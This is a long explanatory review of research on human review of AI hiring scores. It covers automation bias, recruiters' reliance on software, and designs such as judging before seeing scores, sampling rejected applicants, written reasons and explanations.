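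Two older experiments used tasks in which some choices were better than others. *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2022) reports one, run on US crowd workers in August and September 2019. Each participant read eight short professional biographies and picked the four that belonged to a given occupation. The other four came from an easily confused occupation, such as physicians when the task was to pick surgeons. Some participants worked alone, and others saw recommendations from a neural network, a simpler model based on word counts, or a coin flip. The screen looked the same for all three sources and did not reveal which one was used.

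People working alone classified 52% to 61% of the biographies correctly, depending on the occupation. The two real models were right 78% to 89% of the time, and seeing either model's recommendations made people more accurate. But participants accepted the word-count model's wrong recommendations 70% to 81% of the time, compared with 50% to 66% for the neural network's. They also adopted more of the word-count model's bias. That model recognised male surgeons more often than female ones by 16 percentage points, and so did the people who saw its recommendations. Among people who saw the neural network's recommendations, the gap was 3 points, which was not significant. Peng and colleagues suggest that people trusted the word-count model more because its choices were easier to understand, but they did not test this.

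Even recommendations made by coin flip influenced people. They accepted the wrong ones 56% to 67% of the time, although people working alone made mistakes in only 39% to 48% of cases. Their overall accuracy didn't fall, because the recommendations were right as often as they were wrong and people were swayed by both. An employer that monitored only average accuracy could miss this influence, even though it changes which applicants get through.

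These models predate today's language models, and recognising a surgeon's biography is a different task from judging who would be a good surgeon, so the exact rates are of historical interest. The more lasting finding is that two tools with similar accuracy can influence people to different degrees.

Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022), in *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, tested 694 people in France who select staff as part of their work. Participants read an advertisement for a human resources manager and two CVs, one suited to the job and one less suitable. Some got no advice, while the others got a recommendation from either the head of a recruitment agency or a piece of software, for either the right candidate or the wrong one.

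Without advice, 36% of participants ranked the weaker candidate first. When the software recommended that candidate, 55% did, so its advice changed the first choice of roughly one participant in five. When the human expert recommended the weaker candidate, 40% ranked that candidate first, only slightly more than without advice. Yet participants said they trusted the expert more than the software, by about 0.4 points on a nine-point scale. Recruiters can therefore say they trust software less than a person (algorithm aversion) and still follow its wrong advice (automation bias).

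Correct advice from the software did not significantly widen the gap between the scores participants gave the two candidates. It is unclear why only wrong advice made a difference. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux mention that participants may have assumed the software had detected something in the weaker CV that they had missed, which would be a reasonable inference from a surprising recommendation.

The experiment presented human and software advice in different forms, which weakens the comparison. The expert's advice came as excerpts from telephone conversations, while the software ranked the candidates by how closely they matched the job description. A match rate may have persuaded people because it looked precise, whatever its source. The study also used only one vacancy. It predates ChatGPT, so recruiters who now work with AI every day might respond differently.

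### More accurate software and less reading

If people follow software's advice because it is usually right, they could check it less as the software improves. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua models this argument mathematically and tests it on recruiters.

In the model, each applicant is either suitable or not, and the software gives each one a score s between 0 and 1. The share of suitable applicants is p, and a stands for the software's precision. When a is 1 the score contains no information, and higher values make it more reliable. After seeing the score, the reviewer can work out how likely the applicant is to be suitable:

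chance of being suitable = p·sᵃ⁻¹ ÷ [p·sᵃ⁻¹ + (1 − p)·(1 − s)ᵃ⁻¹]

The reviewer can then decide on the score alone or read the application. Reading always leads to the right decision but takes effort, C. If a right decision is worth 1, reading is worth 1 − C, so the reviewer reads only when the applicant's chance of being suitable is between C and 1 − C, and otherwise relies on the score.

Suppose half of all applicants are suitable, C is 0.2, and an applicant scores 0.3. With a precision of 2, the software would be right 75% of the time if it decided alone, and a score of 0.3 means a 30% chance that the applicant is suitable. Rejecting the applicant unread would be right 70% of the time. That is worth less than the 0.8 from reading, so the reviewer reads the application. With a precision of 3, the software alone would be right 87.5% of the time, and the same score means a 15.5% chance. Rejecting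 the applicant unread would then be right 84.5% of the time, which is worth more than the 0.8 from reading, so the reviewer doesn't read the application.

Over all possible scores, the reviewer in this example reads 60% of applications with the weaker software and 26% with the better one. About 96% of the final decisions are correct in both cases, because the reviewer reads less when the software is better, which almost cancels the software's improvement. For other values, better software can make the final decisions worse.

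This reviewer is acting rationally, since reading more would take more effort than it is worth to them. But a suitable applicant with a score of 0.3, who would get through with the weaker software, is rejected with the better one. To keep the mathematics simple, Dell'Acqua assumed that a reviewer who reads never makes a mistake. Real recruiters gain less from reading, so the model's estimate of the loss is too high.

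For the experiment, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to assess 44 applications each for a software engineering job and pick the candidates whose mathematical ability was above a threshold. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so each had a correct answer. Recruiters worked without software or with a tool that was right about 75%, 85% or nearly 100% of the time. Those with a tool knew how accurate it was and practised with it before the assessments that counted.

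Recruiters followed the 85% tool in 74% of cases and the 75% tool in 53%. Those without a tool spent about 20 seconds on each application, and those with the 75% tool spent about 10 seconds more. Recruiters with the 85% tool took about as long as those without one, so the title's image of people falling asleep fits only partly.

The effect on accuracy is much less certain. Recruiters made the right decision 72.3% of the time without a tool, 74.4% with the 85% tool and 75.4% with the 75% tool. The difference between the two tools could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). On a second measure, which also counted recruiters' confidence, those with the 75% tool did better, but the difference was borderline significant.

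Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, but is more optimistic about the results on time and effort. He also points out that the descriptions of the two tools differed in wording as well as in percentages. One tool was described as having performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the other as having performed "well" and made "some" mistakes. Recruiters may have reacted more to this wording than to the difference between 85% and 75%. If so, the way a vendor describes its product could affect how carefully recruiters check it.

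### Recruiters at a Danish job portal

The evidence most favourable to human review comes from recruiters' everyday work. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 jobs that recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025 at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works.

These recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people who might suit a vacancy, rather than screening applicants. They contact about 23 people per job. Software first shows them a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can use or skip. They used the list for 37,070 jobs and skipped it for 21,695. When they used it, they usually searched the database themselves afterwards.

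Kaya and Bogers divided the share of women in the database whom recruiters contacted by the same share for men. They also calculated what this ratio would have been if the company had contacted the software's top candidates without involving a recruiter.

| Who chose the candidates | Ratio of women's selection rate to men's |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 0.699 |
| Recruiters alone | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who used the software's list | 0.854 |

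When recruiters used the list, the candidates they took from it had a ratio of 0.791, and the candidates they then found on their own had a ratio of 0.876. Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and software together were fairer than either alone, and that looking at the recommendations improved the recruiters' later searches.

The data don't fully support that conclusion, because the recruiters decided for each job whether to use the list. They based this partly on the industry and on how difficult the job seemed, so the two groups of jobs may have differed already. They seem to have differed, since the software's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710 in the jobs where recruiters used the list and 0.699 across all jobs, which implies about 0.68 where they didn't use it. The recruiters had no influence on these lists, so the difference must come from the jobs or the available candidates.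 This difference of about 0.03 could account for much of the 0.04 by which recruiters with the list outperformed recruiters without it.

The comparison with software alone is more convincing because both figures come from the same jobs. In the 37,070 jobs where recruiters used the list, the software's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710 and the people recruiters contacted had a ratio of 0.854, so the recruiters clearly did not just copy the software. However, the ratio compares the recruiters' choices with everyone in the database, whatever their occupation, so it does not show whether equally qualified men and women had equal chances. Jobindex also doesn't know who got the jobs.

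The recruiters at Jobindex could correct the software more easily than Wilson and colleagues' participants could. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs, dates of birth and gender, so the recruiters judged them mainly by their experience and skills. In the experiment, race was visible on the CVs and was almost the only thing that distinguished the candidates the software favoured. The candidates at Jobindex also differed in how well they suited the job, which gave recruiters reasons to depart from the list.

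The Jobindex recruiters could also run their own searches and find women the software had left out, which could partly make up for its omissions. A manager who works down a ranked list of applicants and stops when there are enough good ones makes no such second search. The Danish results therefore show that recruiters can correct software when they search independently, but not that a manager who only confirms its rejections would do the same.

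### Recruiters who feel in control

Recruiters may not notice how much they rely on software. Between September and December 2025, Surati, Bellini and Black interviewed 22 US recruiters who used generative AI (*Resume-ing Control*, 2026). Almost all said they made the hiring decisions themselves and AI handled only minor tasks, but many of them described rarely checking what it produced.

One recruiter compared her company's screening tool to a filter and said she did not need to double-check whom it removed. Another used an AI agent that approved about 15% of candidates, whom she could move to an interview "almost blindly". She still felt in control because she was responsible for the result and the software did only what she told it to do. She was confident about the candidates the agent had approved, but any omission errors would be among the other 85%, where someone who trusts the agent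 has little reason to look.

Software also influenced decisions for which it gave no score. Recruiters used it to write job descriptions, interview questions and the criteria for assessing answers, and to summarise interviews for the hiring manager. One said that full transcripts were available but people very rarely read them. At another company, a team assessed candidates with AI-written criteria without noticing that one item did not belong, which led to inappropriate rankings. A manager who ignores every score may therefore still be judging applicants by criteria that software wrote.

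Several of the recruiters interviewed had also become suspicious of CVs that matched a job too perfectly, because they assumed the applicant had used AI. This distrust differs from algorithm aversion. Some recruiters responded by relying more on gut feeling or on whether an applicant would fit the company's culture. Surati and colleagues warn that this could bring back biases the software was supposed to reduce. A high match score might even count against an applicant whose CV looks too polished.

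These accounts show how recruiters think about their work, but not how often AI changed a decision. The researchers interviewed 19 of the 560 people they contacted through LinkedIn, plus three they found through acquaintances and referrals. Recruiters who agree to spend an hour discussing AI may be more enthusiastic or more worried about it than most.

### When reviewers defer, correct or ignore

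Reviewers are most likely to defer when the applicants look similar, when they believe the software is accurate, and when they have little time. Time pressure has the least direct evidence. At Jobindex, the ratio of women to men varied from month to month, which Kaya and Bogers attribute to busy periods when recruiters spent less time on each job. In jobs where recruiters used the list, the ratio also rose with the attention candidates received, from 0.73 among those they saw in the results to 0.78 among those whose CVs they opened and 0.85 among those they contacted. This fits the idea that recruiters correct more when they read more closely, although they chose which CVs to open.

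People who think a tool's recommendations are poor may still follow them. Some of Wilson and colleagues' participants thought the software's recommendations were poor, but when it recommended only non-White candidates for well-paid jobs, even these participants were 45% less likely to favour White candidates than they had been without advice.

People correct advice more readily when they can recognise what is wrong with it. Among participants who said that the recommendations had not mattered to them, one-sided advice changed choices by 4% on average when it fitted common racial stereotypes, and by 49% when it was just as one-sided but ran against them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the participants noticed the familiar bias and missed the unfamiliar one. Dell'Acqua's recruiters also checked more closely when they expected errors, reading for longer when they knew that their tool made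 more mistakes. To correct advice, a reviewer also needs some basis for a different judgment, which a colour or a number alone does not provide.

Recruiters' professional experience does not reliably predict whether they will follow the software's advice. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux found that recruiters with more expertise were more likely to follow wrong advice, as were those who rated their own judgment above the software's. More conscientious recruiters were less likely to follow it. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, experienced recruiters departed from the advice more often than others, while Wilson and colleagues found that hiring experience had no significant effect. These results may not conflict, because the studies measured experience differently, but an employer could not safely assume that a senior reviewer will catch the software's mistakes.

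Some reviewers ignore advice even when they have good reason to accept it. Dell'Acqua told one group of recruiters that their tool had been right in more than 99% of cases, and they could confirm this during the practice round. They still overruled it about 15% of the time. This algorithm aversion can help an applicant whom the software has underrated, but overruling a tool this accurate is far more likely to introduce a mistake than to correct one.

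## What makes human review change decisions

Human review of a low score before rejection changes the outcome only if the reviewer can recognise a wrong score and will act on it. The reviewer needs time to read the application, information beyond the score, the competence to judge that information, the authority to depart from the score, and a reason to do so. Even if an employer provides four of these, the review may change nothing, for example if a well-trained manager with full authority has only ten seconds per applicant.

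### What a reviewer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines effective oversight by four conditions. The overseer needs causal power, meaning the ability to change the outcome, and epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge to see that something is going wrong and what to do about it. They also need enough self-control to stay focused on the task and carry out their decisions, and fitting intentions, meaning that they want to do the job properly. All four are matters of degree, and how much of each is enough depends on the task.

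According to Sterz and colleagues, someone with the first three is also morally responsible for the result. So a manager who had no way to notice a wrong score isn't responsible for missing it, and the responsibility falls on whoever designed the review.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) illustrates these conditions with a hiring example. Software trained on 1,000 earlier applicants transcribes recorded interviews and rates each applicant's fit from 0 to 100%. The main risk is that it rates someone too low. A manager who sees only "41%" and an override button has causal power but no epistemic access, because they can override the score but can't tell whether it is wrong. To check the score, the manager would have to watch the recording or read the transcript. If each recording lasted 20 minutes, watching 500 would take 167 hours.

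The recruiters interviewed by Surati and colleagues described losing skill in evaluating applicants while using the software. The problem was worst among junior recruiters, who had less experience to fall back on. Training can help, and Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who had practised on a system's mistakes became better at noticing them later.

Reviewers need real authority to change decisions. Sterz and colleagues call an override that nobody acts on a pseudo-option. But more authority does not always lead to better hiring. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on recruitment software, cites a 2018 study of 15 service-sector firms by Hoffman and colleagues. Hires did worse on average where managers appeared to make more exceptions to job test results. This is a correlation, and the review warns against concluding that less human discretion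 is always better. Still, the finding suggests that an employer should check whether overrides improve decisions before encouraging them.

Reviewers may have the least reason to depart from a score when an applicant most needs them to. Sterz and colleagues describe a human resources manager who is supposed to prevent unfairness and also to invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if correcting an unfair score means inviting someone who looks less suitable. Pressure from management can add to the problem. One recruiter interviewed by Surati and colleagues said that using AI to be more productive would be a company goal for the next year, which gives recruiters little reason to spend time on applications that the software has ranked last.

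*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) proposes making overseers' jobs more satisfying, so that they identify with the work and see their contribution as meaningful. The proposal comes from workshops and theories of work design, so it is more a reasonable idea about motivation than evidence that decisions improve.

Kaya and Bogers think the workflow at the Danish job portal meets the four conditions. This is plausible because the recruiters could search the whole database themselves. A manager who confirms a list of rejections on a dashboard may meet only the first condition.

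### Ben Green's criticism and the replies to it

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies and argued that people are unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies legitimise flawed tools by making it look as if someone is in control. An agency can answer any objection to an algorithm by pointing to the human who makes the final decision, without having to fix the algorithm or ask whether it should be using it.

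Green wrote about government, but he extended his criticism to companies in a Slate article, which the Berkman Klein Center summarises in *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021). His criticism, which covers even "meaningful" human involvement, fits hiring well. A vendor can say that its software only advises, the employer can say that its managers decide, and the managers can say that they trusted the software. In Hindi (2025), in *Green*, he adds that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

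Green instead proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency must justify its use and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification. An employer could do something similar by adding applications with deliberately wrong scores to a trial run and counting how many its managers catch. If they catch few, the employer would know that its human review does not protect applicants.

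Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence on oversight is mixed but draw a more hopeful conclusion from it. They cite cases in which operators caught automated errors, and research on what helps people do so. They also describe a method in which the software produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, that answer stands. If it has several, a person chooses among them. This has made decisions more accurate on some tasks. In hiring, this method would send a reviewer the applicants for whom the software produced more than one answer. But it would automatically reject those for whom the only answer was rejection, even when that answer was wrong.

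The broadest evidence on whether people and AI decide better together is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

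The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI were more accurate on their own. When the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. When people were more accurate, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone. In one set of experiments, people recognised fake hotel reviews 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they got 69%. With pictures of birds, people got 81% right and the AI 73%, and together they got 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to distrust the software.

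Employers seldom know which of these situations they are in. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment were in the same situation as the people judging hotel reviews, because the tool that was right about 85% of the time would have been more accurate without them.

Later work has partly confirmed the pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear, again found that people with AI do better than people alone, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. But *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall loss or gain when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

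These results support Green's claim that people are often poor overseers, but they measure average performance, and improving that is not the only purpose of a review. Sterz and colleagues consider its main purpose to be reducing risk. A reviewer might lower average accuracy by making a few extra mistakes on ordinary applications, but still be worth having if they stopped the software from excluding everyone with a career break. An employer that wants to rely on reviewers to do this would need its own evidence that they do.

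### Judging before seeing the score

A simple way to protect a reviewer's judgment is to ask for it before showing the score. A reviewer who sees the score first can anchor on it and pay more attention to whatever in the application agrees with it.

Buçinca and colleagues tested this idea and two other ways of making people think before they accept advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They analysed the answers of 199 US crowd workers, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first and could then revise their answer, or had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

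The table shows how often participants identified the ingredient to replace. It combines the three methods of making people think, because their results did not differ significantly.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

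When people were made to think, their correct answers more than tripled on questions the AI got wrong, but they still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy rose by only one point. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so a 19-point gain on those should have raised overall accuracy by almost five points. The smaller rise implies that participants did about five points worse when the AI was right, because they also rejected more of its good suggestions.

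If a wrongly rejected applicant loses more than the employer loses by interviewing an extra person, an employer might accept some unnecessary interviews to catch more wrong rejections. However, the experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than waiting, and choosing ingredients is very different from choosing employees.

Participants also did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. On a stricter measure that also required the best substitute, the improvement on questions the AI got wrong was significant only among participants who enjoy demanding mental work. A recruiter under pressure might therefore enter a token rating just to make the score appear.

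Judging first also removes most of the time saved by scoring. In the example of 10,000 applications, a manager who judged everyone before seeing any scores would again spend 833 hours reading. Using the method only on the 500 applications that the manager reads anyway would take less time, but the software would have to shuffle the list as well as hide the scores, because the order reveals them.

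### Evidence without a recommendation

Another design shows reviewers evidence bearing on the possible answers and lets them choose without a recommendation. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared this design with software that recommends an answer. People performed about equally well with both, but the recommendations made them willing to answer yes on less evidence.

The study used signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart from how much evidence they demand before saying yes. Sensitivity, written d′, measures the ability to tell cases apart:

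d′ = z(share of true cases accepted) − z(share of false cases accepted)

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

Suppose half of a group of applicants are suitable. One reviewer advances 84% of the suitable applicants and 50% of the unsuitable ones. A stricter reviewer advances 50% of the suitable applicants and 16% of the unsuitable ones. Both have a d′ of 1 and both are right 67% of the time. An employer that compared only their accuracy would not see that the lenient reviewer turns away 16% of the suitable applicants while the strict one turns away half of them.

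In hiring, a greater readiness to say yes would help applicants if reviewers were asked whether to advance them, but hurt applicants if reviewers were asked whether to confirm their rejection. Each person in the study made only 20 decisions, and its authors call for research with larger samples and in other settings.

Software that makes no recommendation still influences the decision if it selects the evidence a manager sees. If an AI summary of an interview left out an applicant's best answer, the manager would have no score to question and might not realize anything was missing. Direct links to passages in the application would at least make checking faster.

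### Reading a random sample of low scorers

Neither design helps applicants whose applications nobody opens. An employer could estimate how many suitable people it loses this way by having a reviewer read a random sample of the unread applications. This suggestion is based more on arithmetic than on experiments.

A 5% sample of the 9,500 unread applications in the earlier example is 475 applications. Reading them at five minutes each takes almost 40 hours, nearly as long as reading the top 500.

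Each suitable applicant among the 9,500 has a 5% chance of being in the sample. If there are K suitable applicants, the chance that the sample misses all of them is about 0.95 to the power of K.

| Suitable applicants among the 9,500 | Expected number in the sample | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 40% |
| 58 | 3 | 95% |
| 95 | 5 | 99% |
| 475 | 24 | almost 100% |

A sample like this detects large problems much more reliably than small ones. If the reviewer finds nobody suitable, the employer can be fairly confident that it has overlooked fewer than about 60 people, but not that it has overlooked none. If the reviewer finds 24, the best estimate is that there are 480 suitable people among the unread applications, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 320 to 700. For a scheme with 100 places, that would be a strong reason to doubt the score or the cut-off.

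A smaller sample is still useful. Reading 100 of the 9,500 takes just over eight hours. If none of the 100 is suitable, the employer has probably overlooked fewer than 280 suitable applicants.

Differences between groups are much harder to detect. Suppose 100 of the 475 sampled applicants belong to a minority group, and 10% of that group are suitable compared with 5% of the others. The software would be overlooking suitable people in the minority group at twice the rate, but a standard statistical test would detect this less than half the time. An employer could improve the chance of detection by sampling more heavily from the smaller group or combining the results of several hiring rounds.

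The figures also assume that the reviewer can recognise a suitable applicant. A reviewer who mistakenly approved 5% of unsuitable applicants would approve 24 people in a sample that contained no suitable ones. A reviewer who knew that every application had scored badly might make the opposite mistake and approve nobody. To address both problems, the employer could mix the sample with applications from the top 500 and hide the scores. The reviewer in the example invited 60% of the top 500. If they approved 5% of the low scorers under these conditions, the score would be separating applicants fairly well, but if they approved 45%, the ranking would be adding little and thousands of people would be losing their chance because of it.

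Random selection is important because it can include applicants whom the software badly misread and placed near the bottom. Reading only the applications just below the cut-off would be a good way to correct small errors, but it would miss these applicants. Sterz and colleagues mention a tool that could pick out the applicants whose evaluation was obviously fair, leaving fewer for a person to check. That would save time, but the reviewer would then depend on a second piece of software that could overlook the same people.

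Sampling directly helps few applicants because it reaches only one in 20 of the suitable people whose applications would otherwise go unread. The rest benefit only if the employer acts on the result by lowering the cut-off, changing the software or reopening the round. If reviewers read the sample after rejections have gone out, it could help only future applicants.

### Written reasons

Requiring a reviewer to write down why they are rejecting someone could make them look at the application. People who expect to justify a decision may prepare for it more carefully, though they may also feel more stress. Green names written justification as a measure that researchers still need to evaluate, so the case for it rests more on theory than on evidence.

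The effect of requiring reasons probably depends on which decisions need one. Sterz and colleagues warn that reviewers who must file a report whenever they override the software may go along with it when they have no good explanation ready. A manager with a vague but correct feeling that an applicant deserves a closer look would then find it easier to reject the applicant. An employer that wants managers to question low scores should therefore ask for a reason when they confirm a rejection, or for every decision, and not just when they disagree with the software.

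A reason also has to refer to the application. A manager could write "low match score" without reading the application, but "no experience of supervising staff" can be checked against the CV. Writing reasons for 9,500 rejections would take 158 hours, even at one minute each. Managers would be tempted to paste the same sentence each time or have a language model write the reasons, and the text would then not show whether they had reviewed the applications. It would be more realistic to require reasons only for the applications a manager reads, including those in a random sample.

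### Do explanations make reviewers rely less on wrong scores?

Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations on how well people and AI performed together, although many people expect a reviewer who can see why the software gave a low score to notice when the reasons are bad.

Bansal and colleagues ran some of the most careful experiments in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). Crowd workers judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from the US law school admission test. Each version of the experiment had about 100 participants. The AI was about as accurate as they were, so blindly following it would not have improved their accuracy much. Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in a review or a short argument for an answer.

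On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer reached 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either, even when an expert had written them. With the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the recommended answer persuaded people to follow the AI whether or not it was right, so they were more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

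When the AI was unsure, one version of the display also highlighted evidence for the other answer. This made people less likely to agree with uncertain recommendations, but their overall accuracy still did not improve significantly.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that explanations had failed to reduce overreliance because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. Their five studies, with 731 people in total, used mazes in which a simulated AI suggested the exit. The AI explained its suggestion with a highlighted path, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

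In small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighted path did not clearly change how often people accepted wrong suggestions. It made them accept fewer in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), where checking whether the line crossed a wall took much less effort than finding the exit unaided. Giving the same route as a written list of moves ("left, left, up") worked no better than giving no explanation. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they earned more money for a correct answer, which supports the idea that reviewers need a reason to check.

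The two sets of results are compatible. Someone who has just read a short beer review gains little from seeing some of its words highlighted, and refuting an argument for the wrong answer to a difficult question can be as hard as solving the question. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that explanations rarely help because they rarely let people verify the advice.

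Some explanations of a hiring score would pass this test. If the explanation is that an applicant has no forklift licence, with a link to the qualifications section of the CV, a reviewer can check it in seconds. If the explanation is that low "resilience" in an online game reduced the score, the application contains nothing to check it against. Even when a reviewer can check a statement against the CV, this shows only whether the software read the CV correctly, and there is no similar way to check whether the applicant would be good at the job.

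Explanations may also need feedback to be useful. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the studies behind an earlier meta-analysis of human-AI teams. When people received both explanations and feedback on whether their decisions were right, the teams tended to do better than either people or AI alone. When people received explanations without feedback, the teams tended to do worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The paper describes the evidence on feedback as tentative, and the experiment by Bansal and colleagues fits it only partly, because participants received feedback after every answer and still gained nothing from the explanations.

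Recruiters cannot easily get such feedback. They may learn after months whether someone they hired is doing well, but almost never learn this about someone they rejected. Practice applications with known errors could teach them to spot a misread CV, but not to predict who will succeed.

The results for fairness are less encouraging. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024), people predicted occupations from short biographies with help from an AI that highlighted the words that had influenced it. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports that these people suspected bias when the highlighted words concerned gender, and were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI than when the words concerned the work. Those overrides were no more accurate. When the highlighted words looked relevant to the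 work, people relied on the AI in a way that reinforced errors matching gender stereotypes.

An explanation can therefore make a biased score look fair by listing respectable reasons for it. The number of overrides is a poor measure of whether reviewers are correcting bias, because they may be reacting to how an explanation looks rather than to whether the score is wrong.

A different kind of explanation had a somewhat better result in a study of parole decisions, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026). When participants saw explanations built around a chosen standard of fairness, a larger share of the people they denied parole went on to reoffend, and overall accuracy barely changed. The explanations did not significantly reduce automation bias, and the authors caution that the effect likely depends on which standard of fairness the designers choose.

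## The case for and against letting a score reject applicants

Reviewers often fail to correct a wrong score, and they can make the decision worse when they overrule software. That is a reason to let the score reject applicants, which would also save the reviewers' time, but only if scores choose people better than recruiters do. Four large studies of real hiring offer evidence on this, though the software could not reject anyone in two of them, and its choices were only simulated in a third.

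### Managers who overruled a job test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that recruit for similar low-skilled service work, comparable to data entry or call-centre jobs. It is the working paper of the 2018 study that linked exceptions to test results with worse hires. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their skills, personality and likely behaviour at work. From the answers, the test vendor's algorithm rated 48% of applicants green, 32% yellow and 20% red. Managers saw the colour and could hire whomever they liked, so the score only informed them (role 2).

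The researchers mainly measured how long new staff stayed. Turnover was expensive for these firms because the median worker left after 99 days, and the first weeks were paid training. The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so the researchers could compare people hired with and without it. Those hired with the test stayed about 25% longer.

The researchers then counted exceptions. A manager makes one by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one goes unhired, or a red one while a yellow or green one does. To compare managers with different applicants, they divided this count by the largest number possible:

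exception rate = exceptions made ÷ most exceptions possible

Suppose three green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each colour. The manager has chosen the yellow applicant over two unhired greens, which counts as two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made six, the maximum, so the exception rate is two out of six, or one third. The actual average rate was 22%.

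Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time. If managers made exceptions because they knew something the test did not measure, those who made more of them should have hired people who stayed longer. When a manager hired a red applicant first and a green one from the same group later, the green applicant stayed roughly 14% longer. Greens hired after yellows stayed 4% longer, but that difference could be due to chance.

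The firms did not assign discretion at random. The records also omit job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have overruled the test. The result held when the researchers looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes declined offers a less likely explanation.

A more serious limit is that output per hour, which six of the firms recorded, hardly differed between colours. Exceptions had no clear effect on it either. A firm that rejected every red applicant would probably have got staff who stayed longer but worked no faster. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms consider limiting managers' discretion, but they warn that this could demoralise managers and that a manager's own impressions may be worth more in complex jobs.

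### Software that chose whom to interview

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) analysed 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. The company's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants on their CVs, and about 90% of the interviews that followed did not lead to a hire. The researchers ranked the applicants with two models and simulated giving the interviews to the top-ranked ones, which put the software in role 5, automatic rejection. The company never used either model.

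One model, of the usual kind, picked the applicants most likely to be hired if interviewed. The other, an exploring model, also gave weight to what could be learned from an interview. Suppose two applicants each have an estimated 10% chance of being hired if interviewed. The first estimate is based on thousands of similar applicants, and the true figure is almost certainly between 9% and 11%. The second is based on a handful, and the true figure could be anywhere from 2% to 25%. The exploring model picks the second applicant, because that person might turn out to be much better than expected, and uses the result of the interview to improve its later estimates.

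| Who chose the interviewees | Hires per 100 interviews | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 10 | 9.4% |
| Usual model | 32 | 4.2% |
| Exploring model | 27 | 24.3% |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants, and the usual model would have cut their already low share of interviews by more than half. Both models would have produced far more hires per interview than the recruiters did.

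The hire rates for the models are estimates, since the company interviewed only some of the people the models picked. The researchers estimated the rest from the results of interviewed applicants with similar records. This works only if the recruiters didn't reject the others for good reasons that are missing from the data. That is plausible, because the recruiters saw little besides the CV. The company also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and those who got past strict recruiters did no better afterwards than those who got past lenient ones, so the strict recruiters were apparently not spotting anything useful.

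"Quality" here means that the company made an offer and the applicant accepted it. If the company's interviewers were prejudiced, a model could score well by predicting their prejudice. Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only a few hires, and these were weak evidence in the models' favour.

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports an experiment in real hiring. A large company trained a model to predict which candidates for software engineering jobs would pass its interviews. For randomly selected candidates, the model's decision on whether to interview them overrode the choice of experienced screeners.

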